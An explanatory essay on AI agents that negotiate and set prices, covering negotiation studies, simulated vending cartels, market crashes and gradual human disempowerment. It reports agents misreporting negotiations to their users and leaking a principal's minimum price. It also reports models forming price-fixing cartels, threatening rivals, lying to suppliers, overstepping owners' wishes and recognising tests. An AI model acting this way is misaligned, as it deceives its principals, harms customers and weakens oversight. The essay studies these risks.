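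Agents with large budgets also tended to settle early, accepting a price because they could afford it. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller with the highest budgets than with the lowest. Part of that gap is automatic, since a buyer who can't pay the list price can only buy at a discount. Even so, raising an agent's spending limit may make it a weaker bargainer.

Weaker models got worse prices when bargaining with stronger ones, even when they stayed within their limits. Against DeepSeek-R1, the strongest reference model used by Zhu and colleagues, buyers using weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than an equally matched buyer would have, and sellers using them received 7% to 14% less than an equally matched seller.

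Newer models avoid many of the worst errors. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which a buyer who knew the likely demand for a product agreed on a quantity and payment with a seller who did not. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the strongest in none. A company that uses a small model to save money therefore still needs an automatic check that each deal is profitable. With a leading model, that check may rarely block a deal.

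Avoiding losses is easier than finding the best deal. Liang and Xu's agents captured 95.4% of the available value, before counting the cost of delay, but they had been given the formulas for calculating that value. In AgenticPay, agents have to work out what the other side cares about. They nearly always reached agreement, but left between 33% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best of the five models) and 43% of the possible joint value unclaimed.

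Suppose the hinge supplier would save $300 by delivering a week later, and the furniture maker would lose only $50 by waiting. If the agents argue only about price, they miss $250 that the two companies could have shared. Neither company's accounts would show the missed gain, and each might reasonably think its agent had done well.

An agent in a real market also has to choose whom to bargain with. Microsoft built *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) to study this in a simulation where customers' agents search for businesses, question them, negotiate and pay. In AgenticPay, adding more buyers or sellers lowered the models' average score from 36.4 to 30.7 out of 100. Much of that fall came from the two open-weight models, which anyone can download, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost less than two points each.

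### What a principal can tell from a deal

An agent can fail seriously in its duties even when the deal it reaches looks good. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on tasks such as claiming refunds and selling goods. The test applied duties from the law on human agents, including being loyal to the person they represent, staying within their authority and keeping that person's secrets. In 48% of 13,755 agreements, the agent breached at least one of these three duties.

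In one case, an internet provider offered a customer's agent a $140 credit. The agent asked for $165 but mentioned that the customer would need at least $145, and the provider paid $145. The customer would see a credit that met her minimum and beat the first offer. She would have to read the conversation to learn that her agent had revealed her minimum.

The opponent in this test followed a script that always exploited such slips, which real opponents often miss. Liu also tested no leading commercial models and switched off reasoning in many of the models that were tested. The best current agents would probably breach their duties less often, but a principal who saw only the agreement would still have trouble spotting the remaining breaches.

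Users cannot rely on an agent's own account of a negotiation. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, agents gave their users false or incomplete reports of the negotiation in about 13% of runs. One agent pressed its user to accept by claiming that the seller would not lower the price, though the seller had never said so. The rate was 46.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra, so choosing the model carefully can evidently help a great deal. False reports had almost no connection with the payout, so nobody could detect them by looking at the results.

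Agents also misrepresented their users to the other side. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.35% of runs with an active user, compared with 2.92% of runs without an active user. One user described a price as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was "non-negotiable". Pan and colleagues used a model to identify many of these faults, so the rates may not be exact.

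Reading the whole conversation would expose a false report, but it would rarely show what price the other side would have accepted. Anthropic could measure Haiku's disadvantage only because agents sold the same things in several markets. The furniture maker could similarly give a random tenth of its hinge orders to a human buyer and compare the prices, which would also keep the buyer in practice. This comparison would not work for a one-off contract, such as a lease, which has no second price.

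### Buying a stronger agent

A company that cannot judge its agent's deals, but knows that better models bargain better, may buy a better model. This takes far less effort than reading the agent's conversations or running comparisons. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect demand for agents to depend partly on how users weigh the quality of decisions against the effort they save. A stronger agent improves the quality of decisions without requiring more effort from the user.

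The advantage may not last, however. By Project Deal's estimates, if a seller and a buyer both switched from Haiku to Opus, the price would rise by only 23 cents. Each side has a reason to upgrade, but if both did, their gains would nearly cancel out and both would be paying for a more expensive model.

The upgrade has some benefit, because stronger models can find deals that are better for both sides. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the strongest tier captured 98.9% of the available value and the weakest 91.0%. But a more capable model did not always get the larger share. Qwen's strongest model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other developers' models. A company could therefore pay for a leading model and get worse terms without finding out.

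Liang and Xu also found that how patient the agents were told to be explained 90% of the variation in shares that the experiment's design could account for. This does not necessarily contradict Project Deal, where people mostly described a bargaining style, because Liang and Xu gave each agent a number for the cost of delay, which the other side also knew. The right setting depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so a company would need to test its instructions rather than assume that tough-sounding ones work.

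A stronger agent may well get better prices, but it does not make the human buyer better at judging them. It may also make that buyer look unnecessary. If the company then stops employing buyers, it loses the people who could have run the comparison on the hinge orders.

Developers may settle some of these questions for their customers. 凤凰网科技's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying the *Financial Times*, describes Anthropic as working on norms for negotiation between models. The company is reportedly weighing how often an agent should consult its user and how suspicious it should be of the other side. It has also explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules. Anthropic declined to comment.

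According to the same report, tough agents had a slight advantage in Project Swap, while some cooperative ones deliberately accepted books their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would go home with a book. Many owners would probably have approved, but if they had not asked for this, the agents overreached, even though they meant well. Agents that make concessions for one another's owners might also collude at the expense of people outside the deal.

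## Collusion and chain reactions among agents

Suppose two hinge suppliers use agents to set their prices, and both quote the furniture maker $1.90. The furniture maker's agent is allowed to pay up to $2.00, so it buys, and the purchase passes its spending check. If the suppliers' agents had competed, the price would have been $1.40, but they settled on a minimum of $1.90, perhaps without communicating. The suppliers told their agents to maximise profit, and neither asked for a price agreement.

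Collusion is cooperation between parties who are supposed to compete, at the expense of someone else. Agents can also do harm without cooperating, if each reacts sensibly to what the others have just done and the reactions build on one another. Either way, the group does something no owner chose, even though every agent may be following its instructions.

### How a price floor holds

One agent can propose a price floor to another by email, or by raising its own price and seeing whether the other follows. Keeping the floor is harder, because each seller can earn more by secretly going below it.

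Say a hinge costs each supplier $1.30 to make. Local workshops buy 10,000 hinges a week from whichever supplier is cheaper, and split their orders equally if the prices match. At the competitive price of $1.40, each supplier earns $500 a week. At the floor of $1.90, each earns $3,000. A supplier that drops to $1.80 while the other stays at $1.90 sells all 10,000 hinges and earns $5,000, so cheating brings in an extra $2,000 a week until the other supplier reacts.

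The other supplier can punish the cheat by returning to $1.40. Each then earns $500 a week, $2,500 less than at the floor, so one week of price war costs the cheat more than it gained from a week of cheating. If both agents can work this out, neither cuts its price, and the workshops keep overpaying by $5,000 a week.

A price floor is harder to maintain if punishment comes late. A supplier that cheats for four weeks before anyone notices gains $8,000, and a price war would have to last more than three weeks to cancel that gain. Human sales managers might well take weeks to notice a rival's discount, but an agent can check public prices every minute. A floor is also harder to maintain with more sellers. With five suppliers, each earns only $1,200 a week at the floor, so one that cheats gains $3,800 a week and loses $1,000 for each week of price war. The threat of a price war also doesn't deter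 a supplier in its last week before leaving the market, because it has no future profit to lose.

### Earlier research on pricing algorithms

Economists found that software could learn this behaviour before companies had language-model agents to do their pricing. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market, round after round. The programs could see past prices but could not send messages, and nobody had told them to cooperate. The researchers measured collusion as

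Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

where π is the sellers' average profit, πᴺ their profit under normal competition and πᴹ their profit if they acted as a single monopoly. A Δ of 0 means full competition and 1 means a perfect cartel. Two programs typically ended up between 0.7 and 0.9. In the main version of the experiment, Δ fell from 0.85 with two sellers to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

High prices alone could have meant that the programs had not learned to compete, so the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both raised their prices back to the earlier level. The programs had evidently learned to punish price cuts. But learning this took them hundreds of thousands of rounds in a market that never changed, and a real shop would have gone bankrupt long before then.

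Language models removed this obstacle because they start with a good deal of knowledge about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, and the agents soon charged more than the competitive price. All the agents were told to maximise long-run profit, but those whose instructions added that undercutting a competitor usually sells more goods settled on lower prices, though these were still above the competitive level. A business owner could easily write either set of instructions without thinking about collusion.

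Both studies used models that are now outdated. They are still useful because their agents could not talk to rivals, which most recent tests allow.

### Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, the startup behind the San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café, also tests models in simulated businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and a vending machine and has one simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Vending-Bench Arena puts several such machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but each gets its own score.

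Under the prompt for the solo test, the agent's primary goal is to maximise profit, and only its bank balance counts. The Arena prompt goes further and includes a threat to shut down the less profitable agents, according to a third-party page titled *Andon Labs* that summarises Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Mythos Preview.

An early case involved Claude Opus 4.6. Futurism reported that the model formed a price-fixing cartel and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. Secondary accounts disagree on the cartel's size. Claude World, an unofficial site, counts all three competitors as members, but TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* mentions only one rival.

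The results for later models are better documented. The table covers three sets of games. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) report the June and September results. The second also gives Opus 5's record on cartels, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) gives the counts of broken truces.

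| Reported | Models and games | What they did about prices |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5; five games | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3; six games | Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six. It broke 11 truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7; four games | None colluded |

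An agent can help enforce a price floor that it didn't propose. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model considers whether it might get reported for collusion, decides that the simulation allows it, accepts the agreement and raises its main drink prices by about 34%. When another agent's prices fell, Opus 4.8 emailed that agent to say that Opus 4.8 and a third agent had far deeper reserves and would outlast it in a price war, and asked it to restore the agreed prices. This threat is the hinge suppliers' punishment, stated openly. Andon Labs also found agents dividing up the market instead of fixing prices.

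Fable 5 was a more active organiser than Opus 4.8. In other business simulations, Andon Labs found cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to propose coordination, but the share of its emails that dealt with coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

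The text Fable 5 wrote to itself is perhaps more worrying than the count. It ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it do so. Andon Labs tentatively suggests that the model's limits may depend on how easily someone could detect the behaviour rather than on how much harm it does. That would be bad for oversight, but a handful of simulated businesses isn't enough evidence to establish it.

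Opus 5 was no more consistent. According to TechRepublic, it recognised that price-fixing might break US competition law, then proposed price floors and a division of products between the machines. It also broke eleven truces. An agent that breaks its word that often is untrustworthy for the company using it, but customers gain when a price floor collapses. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Customers would probably have paid more if all three models had been more honest with one another.

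Collusion didn't bring victory either. Fable 5 finished behind both of its rivals, including GPT-5.5, which had refused every invitation to collude. GPT-5.6 Sol won its games against Opus 5 while paying out $655 in refunds, compared with $8.54 for Opus 5. (Some press reports give Opus 5 a winning balance of $11,182 in these games, but Andon Labs lists that figure among the model's solo results.) So, at least in this simulation, an owner doesn't need a colluding agent to make a profit. Collusion may still be profitable, since a cartel can raise the earnings of all its members without determining which of them comes first.

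A group of agents may also raise prices because one of them controls the others. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then tried to control its prices by threatening to cut off its supply. Fable 5 planned much the same. The owner of the dependent business might see nothing alarming at first, because a rival's wholesale offer can be the cheapest available. By the time the rival makes its threat, the business may have no other supplier.

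### What the simulated cartels can tell us

The agents could report unfair behaviour to management. But TechRepublic, citing TechCrunch, says every report received the same automatic reply, that it "may or may not be acted upon", and nobody ever intervened. Reporting a cartel therefore neither helped the agent that reported it nor led to any penalty for the cartel's members. The games test how agents behave when nobody enforces the rules, and provide little evidence of how the same agents would behave under a manager who fined them or shut them down.

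Explicitly prohibiting collusion might also help. TechRepublic mentions research on AI systems that manage other AI systems, in which an explicit instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. That research concerned coercion rather than price-fixing, but Opus 4.8's reasoning suggests that rules also affected its decisions about collusion. It joined one agreement after concluding that nothing forbade it, and declined another because it thought collusion was probably against the rules. Andon Labs considers this a weaker motive than that of the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused to collude on ethical grounds. An agent that refuses only to avoid punishment will presumably stop refusing where punishment is unlikely.

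The agents also often know they are in a simulation. This could make them behave worse, because no real customer pays the inflated price, or better, because they suspect someone is grading them. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an extreme case from the solo test. Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the benchmark and remembered details from the paper about it. It mistook a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions, ordered too cautiously to get wholesale prices, and came twelfth. Its behaviour in the test is therefore a poor guide to how it would run a real shop.

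This also makes September's good results harder to judge. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time, a large change from Opus 5, which had colluded in all six of its games. Anthropic may have trained Opus 5.5 not to collude, but the model may also have become better at guessing what testers want. The other models in the game matter too. Opus 4.8 joined cartels in June only because Fable 5 invited it, and if none of the September models proposed an agreement, those games did not test whether they would have accepted one.

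The models refused to collude, but all three deceived their suppliers. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were what it had paid before. Grok 4.7 lied to its rivals as well. GPT-6 Sol, the most profitable of the three, was the first GPT model that Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers, so newer models do not always behave better than older ones.

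*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on an online forum, describes similar collusion in eight-round auctions where all the bidders were language models with a messaging channel. All the models tested used the channel to agree on prices and enforce them, although nothing in their instructions hinted at doing so. As in the Arena, the agents could talk freely in private, which probably made collusion much easier than it would be between strangers in a large market.

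### The flash crash, step by step

The other danger is a chain reaction. The 2010 flash crash began with one seller, according to the joint report of the two US market regulators, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how long the sale took.

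High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts, but these firms rarely hold anything for long, and within minutes they were selling too, largely to one another. In the fourteen seconds after 2:45:13 they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster, although the number of people who wanted to own the contracts had not risen.

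The futures price fell about 3% in four minutes, then another 1.7% in fifteen seconds. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds. That was enough for buyers to return, and the price began to recover.

The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Prices were moving so fast that many firms' trading systems had paused automatically so that staff could check for faulty data. Each pause was a sensible precaution, but together they removed most of the offers to buy, and some sales went through at placeholder prices that no one had expected to use. Shares in several large companies briefly sold for a cent, while others sold for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

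Investigators still disagree on the causes. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing deceptive orders that contributed to the crash, but economists dispute how much difference he made. Whatever his influence, the fund's program followed its owner's instructions exactly, and the damage depended on how other firms' programs reacted.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

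Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. A 2013 order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, describes its failure. In late July 2012, Knight was installing new software for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. A technician copied the software to seven of the company's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held an old function unused since 2003. The new software reused the signal that had once switched that function on.

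From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders began to reach the eighth server. The old function bought and sold shares to fill them, but it could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept trading.

Knight's engineers then made a reasonable guess about the cause and removed the new software from the other seven servers, which started the old function there too. By the time they stopped it, about 45 minutes after the opening, Knight had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over $460 million. Outside investors had to rescue the company within days, and it merged with a rival the next year.

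Knight's staff were competent and had full authority over their own servers, and nobody was deceiving them. But they lacked usable information and time, and their first attempt to intervene made things worse. An office that had to switch off a group of agents quickly could make a similar mistake, such as stopping the agent that was cancelling bad orders rather than the one placing them.

### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

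Knight is a precedent for the speed of such failures but not for interaction among agents, since the fault lay in one company's software. The flash crash is a closer precedent, but its trading programs followed fixed rules and acted within thousandths of a second. A purchasing agent that reads emails and thinks about them may need seconds or minutes, and a delivery of timber takes days, so people have more chance to step in. The agent might also notice that a price of one cent makes no sense and ask somebody, whereas the programs of 2010 could only stop.

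Other differences make agents look more dangerous. A share market has a central exchange, with a complete record of trades and the power to pause or cancel them. No central body can pause all the purchasing agents in an industry or cancel thousands of their contracts. The trading programs affected one another mainly through prices and volumes, but agents can also pass on rumours, false reports and hidden instructions, so an error can change form as it spreads. The trading firms had also each written their own programs, whereas thousands of companies may rent the same few models, so their agents may all react in the same way at once.

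A slower chain reaction might involve twenty workshops that each use 5,000 hinges a week. Each workshop has an agent that orders two extra weeks' stock if the price rises by 5%. One agent misreads an email about a delay and orders 15,000 hinges instead of 5,000, which raises total orders from 100,000 to 110,000. The supplier's agent detects the 10% rise in demand and raises its price by 5%. The next week, the other nineteen agents order 15,000 hinges each, or 285,000 in all, though no workshop is making more furniture than before. Those nineteen workshops then need no hinges for two weeks, and if the supplier has hired people to meet the rush, it has no work for them.

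People cause shortages like this too, as when shoppers empty supermarket shelves. But twenty human buyers would probably not all react in the same week, and one might phone the supplier and find out that there was no delay. The example exaggerates the effect by giving every agent the same rule. If half of them waited a week, the surge would be much smaller.

### Why separate supervision misses the group

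*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts failures among agents by what the agents want. Miscoordination happens when agents with compatible goals get in each other's way, as the workshops' agents do when they create a shortage none of them wants. Conflict arises when their goals differ, as when Mythos made a competitor dependent on its supplies and then threatened to cut them off. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. The distinction matters in practice because better communication might have prevented the hinge shortage but would help a cartel.

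The paper also lists seven factors that make such failures more likely. They include network effects, where a small change in how agents are connected has large consequences, and destabilising dynamics, such as the feedback in the flash crash. Another factor is selection pressure: if owners keep the most profitable agents and replace the rest, agents that collude successfully may spread even if no owner looked for that trait. The Arena's threat to shut down the losers is a crude version of this pressure.

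Supervising each agent separately misses these failures partly because no single action looks wrong. A buyer who reviews the workshop's order for 15,000 hinges sees a rising price and a purchase within the limit, and would very likely approve it. Testing one agent at a time also misses these failures. Fable 5 could not have formed a cartel in the solo version of Vending-Bench, where it had no rivals to write to.

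The supervisor may also work for someone who gains from collusion. A hinge supplier's owner who sees profits rise from $500 to $3,000 a week has little reason to ask why. The furniture maker has a reason to ask, but it sees only two matching quotes, which could equally come from competition between suppliers with the same costs. To detect collusion, somebody would have to compare both suppliers' prices with their costs over time, or read their agents' messages to each other.

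Collusion between language models can be easier to detect. The Arena agents colluded in plain English and often wrote that they knew it was wrong, so anyone reading their messages could have caught them. A supplier that searched its own agent's emails for price agreements would find the crude cases. But Calvano's programs kept prices high without sending any messages, and if companies penalise agents only for what they write to rivals, the agents may learn to collude without messages too.

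## When delegated authority can no longer be taken back

Suppose the furniture maker learns that its purchasing agent has been telling suppliers how much it is allowed to spend, and the company wants people to do the buying again. It has the right to switch the agent off and is able to do so. But somebody still has to buy hinges the next morning, and how hard that is depends on what the company has given up since the agent took over the buying.

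### What makes reversal expensive

Once an agent does the buying, some buyers leave, retire or move to other jobs, and the rest get out of practice. Those who go take with them things that nobody wrote down, such as which timber yard is always late in winter.

The work itself also changes. A human buyer might use three suppliers, but an agent can divide one order among eleven and recalculate the shares every hour, for reasons recorded only in its own notes. No person could take over that process as it is, so the company would have to design a simpler one and adapt its stock records and production plan to it. Even a simple task can come to depend on an agent, as counter sales did in Andon Labs' San Francisco shop.

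A contract can outlast a company's use of the agent that signed it, as the Stockholm café's three-year electricity contract might. Some terms also make sense only between agents. If a supplier gives a discount for orders confirmed within a minute, a company that goes back to human buyers will probably lose it. Rivals that keep automating can meanwhile cut their prices, so a company that brings people back has to pay their wages out of lower revenue.

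Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm, and expect people to lose the skills they would need to take charge again. Rich countries depend almost completely on electricity, but engineers still understand the grid and governments still regulate it, so the comparison is less alarming than it sounds. Dependence is much more dangerous when nobody is left who can run things another way.

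### A company that waits too long

Say the furniture maker had four buyers before it adopted the agent, and can raise at most $400,000 in cash and loans. The one-off cost of switching off the agent and returning to human buyers at once is

H + T × D + X

where H is the cost of hiring and training, T the number of weeks before the buyers can do the job properly, D the company's loss in each of those weeks, and X the cost of getting out of the agent's contracts.

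| | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring and training (H) | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Weeks until the buyers are ready (T) | 3 | 26 |
| Loss per week until then (D) | $15,000 | $25,000 |
| Leaving contracts (X) | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Total | $75,000 | $860,000 |

After one year, two of the old buyers still work in the warehouse and a third would come back from retirement. After three years, the company has to recruit strangers and teach them the business. Bad purchasing also does more damage by then, because the production plan relies on the agent. The company can afford the $75,000 it would cost to take purchasing back after one year, but not the $860,000 it would cost after three. By the third year, the company effectively can't control the agent in an emergency, though its legal rights haven't changed.

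Most of the $860,000 comes from the 26-week wait. If the company had buyers ready within seven weeks, it could pay for everything else and survive.

The furniture maker could also avoid the wait by leaving the agent on while the new buyers learn the job. This planned return costs $210,000 in the third year, which the company can afford, although the agent's leaks continue in the meantime. Keeping the buyers afterwards is harder, because four buyers cost $240,000 a year and the agent costs $20,000. In the first year, rivals also pay human buyers, so furniture prices cover the expense. By the third year, rivals have automated and passed the savings on to customers. If the furniture maker now earns $150,000 a year with the agent, it would lose $70,000 a year with human buyers instead.

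The company could prepare for an emergency by keeping one human buyer in practice, at $60,000 a year. Suppose this would cut the wait from 26 weeks to six, and so reduce the cost of an immediate return to human purchasing by $500,000. If there is a 5% chance each year of needing such a return, the buyer saves the company an average of $25,000 a year. A manager who compares that saving with the buyer's cost could reasonably let the buyer go, but the company would then lose its affordable way to return to human purchasing.

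These numbers are invented, and a business that buys little or keeps simple records might be able to take back the authority it delegated even after ten years. A company can also replace a bad agent with another developer's product, perhaps within days. Switching protects the company from a developer that raises its fees, but an agent still makes the same decisions.

### Are the skills disappearing?

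A company can recruit experienced buyers only if some company has trained them, so the hiring of beginners is an important early sign. The evidence is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible.

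The two findings need not conflict, because they come from different researchers using different measures. Comparing groups of young workers should remove the effect of a general slump, but not the effect of a slump that happened to hit AI-exposed industries harder.

Even if AI caused the whole 19% gap, a gap of that size would not wipe out a profession. If it lasted for a generation, there might be roughly a fifth fewer experienced people. They would be more expensive to hire, and the furniture maker might wait longer for buyers, but it could still find some. A loss of skill may also not show up in employment figures. Someone who has held the title of buyer for ten years but only approved an agent's orders may be little better prepared to take over than a new recruit.

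### From companies to societies

A company that has lost its buyers can hire new ones from companies that still employ them. A whole society cannot recruit from outside in the same way, and Kulveit and colleagues address this larger problem. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems cannot work without people, so they have to keep people at least fairly healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

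In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and people have less money to influence what companies produce.

States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research that links this need to the spread of public schooling and political rights. They also point to "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil and can be less attentive to their citizens. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position. If its police and army were also automated, there would be no human officers or soldiers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

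The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs have always needed people to pass them on, so those that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, so an idea that harms people might survive without people to pass it on.

One of these systems might correct the others, but influence between them can also do harm, as when the tobacco industry used its money to shape both laws and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from replacing people to lobby for favourable rules and promote favourable opinions. Those rules and opinions would allow more automation, giving the companies more money to spend on influence. People would meanwhile have less income to spend on opposing the companies, and their government would need their cooperation less.

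People may be richer than ever while making a shrinking share of the decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

Kulveit and colleagues may underrate deliberate choice. Pensioners and severely disabled people often do no paid work, yet many countries support them at great expense because voters want this and expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that working taxpayers fund this support, and that nobody knows how generous a state would be if almost everyone were in the pensioners' position. That is true, but the same uncertainty is a reason to doubt confident predictions that the state would be ungenerous.

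### Low influence and permanent loss

People could lose much of their influence without losing it for good. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) call disempowerment permanent only if people lose both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of getting it back. Delegation alone does not prove this, because people may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Permanent disempowerment would require AI to take over important decisions, human influence to decline as a result, and the means of restoring that influence to disappear. Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for each step and do not estimate how likely the outcome is.

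The chance of permanently losing human influence is the chance that it becomes very low, multiplied by the chance that people then never restore it. A country that automates nearly everything but keeps trained officials, usable records and competing suppliers might have an 80% chance of low influence and, if that happens, a 5% chance of never recovering. Its risk of permanent loss would be 4%. A country that automates less but has let its fallback arrangements decay might have only a 20% chance of low influence but a 50% chance of never recovering from it, which makes its risk 10%. Counting the decisions that agents make in each country would therefore wrongly rank the first country as the riskier one.

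The furniture maker's position in the third year is bad but not permanent in this sense. If every company in the trade returned to human buyers, prices would rise to cover the buyers' wages. No company can bring that about alone, but a law or an industry agreement might.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that recovery could fail for a whole society. In their view, even terrible regimes and ideologies depended on people, so they eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. A system that did not need people would not have to collapse for that reason. This is a serious point, but it requires AI to run mines, power stations, chip factories and armies with almost no human help, which is far more than ordering parts such as hinges.

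*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates how institutions could lose the ability to recover after AI can do most human mental work. In the simulation, visible crises use up money and experts, so institutions neglect slower problems and delegate more to AI. Once human skill falls below a certain level, rebuilding it costs more than institutions will pay. They reach that point in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years if people have formal ways to contest decisions and serious but less visible problems get a guaranteed share of attention. These timelines come from the model's assumptions, including the point of no return, rather than from observed institutions. The simulation shows that the scenario is consistent but provides little evidence that it will happen.

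### Objections to the argument

People may lose control of companies, data centres and agents even if they still legally own them and can live on the profits. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, an essay by Beren Millidge, accepts that living on such profits is a possible future, and perhaps the nearest thing to a good one from a purely human perspective, but Millidge does not think ownership is enough to prevent disempowerment. An owner who can't judge the alternatives will mostly approve what the agent recommends. Ownership also depends on a state that enforces it, and states have seized property before. Kulveit and colleagues accept that income from capital could keep people comfortable while their part in economic decisions shrinks.

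Millions of people already own shares in companies they know almost nothing about, and they still get their dividends. But human auditors, judges and rival managers help protect those shareholders. Ownership would therefore probably protect owners' incomes for longer than their influence, and it would not directly help people who own no capital.

An obedient agent could also warn its principal about this. In the first year, the furniture maker's agent might point out that the company would soon be unable to buy without it, and suggest keeping one human buyer's skills up to date. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from what people want even while every AI system follows its own instructions. The manager in the example could believe the warning, compare $25,000 with $60,000 and still let the buyer go, and managers at a thousand other companies could make the same choice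 after the same accurate warning.

Even so, the objection is strong. Unlike earlier technologies, honest agents could tell their users how dependent they were becoming. If the agents told voters and legislators as well as managers, a country would at least have a chance to act before reversal became too expensive. This depends largely on whether the warnings are honest and whether anyone asks for them. In Pan and colleagues' negotiation experiment, some models misled their users far more often than others.

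States can intervene with taxes, payments to citizens or rules that reserve some decisions for people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this may only shift the burden. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depends on their taxes. It then matters more that the government acts in citizens' interests, but the government has less reason to do so.

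Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, so income that doesn't come from citizens' work need not ruin a state. But Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it still needs people to staff its ministries and police. Its example suggests that a state could manage AI wealth well if it has strong institutions before the money arrives.

People have also long lived with corporations and bureaucracies they don't fully understand. No minister knows everything a tax office does, but ministers can still change the tax rate. This shows that people don't have to understand every detail of a system to control it.

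However, bureaucracy is only partly reassuring as a precedent. The German sociologist Max Weber, writing at the end of the First World War, thought a modern administration was practically indestructible once established, and that its indispensable officials would become the real rulers if nobody checked them. His remedy was a strong elected leader. The philosopher Sandy Berkovski doubts this remedy in *Bureaucrats rule the world, not leaders*, because leaders know only what their officials tell them. He argues that control has to come from officials checking one another, while elections let people remove a bad leader peacefully.

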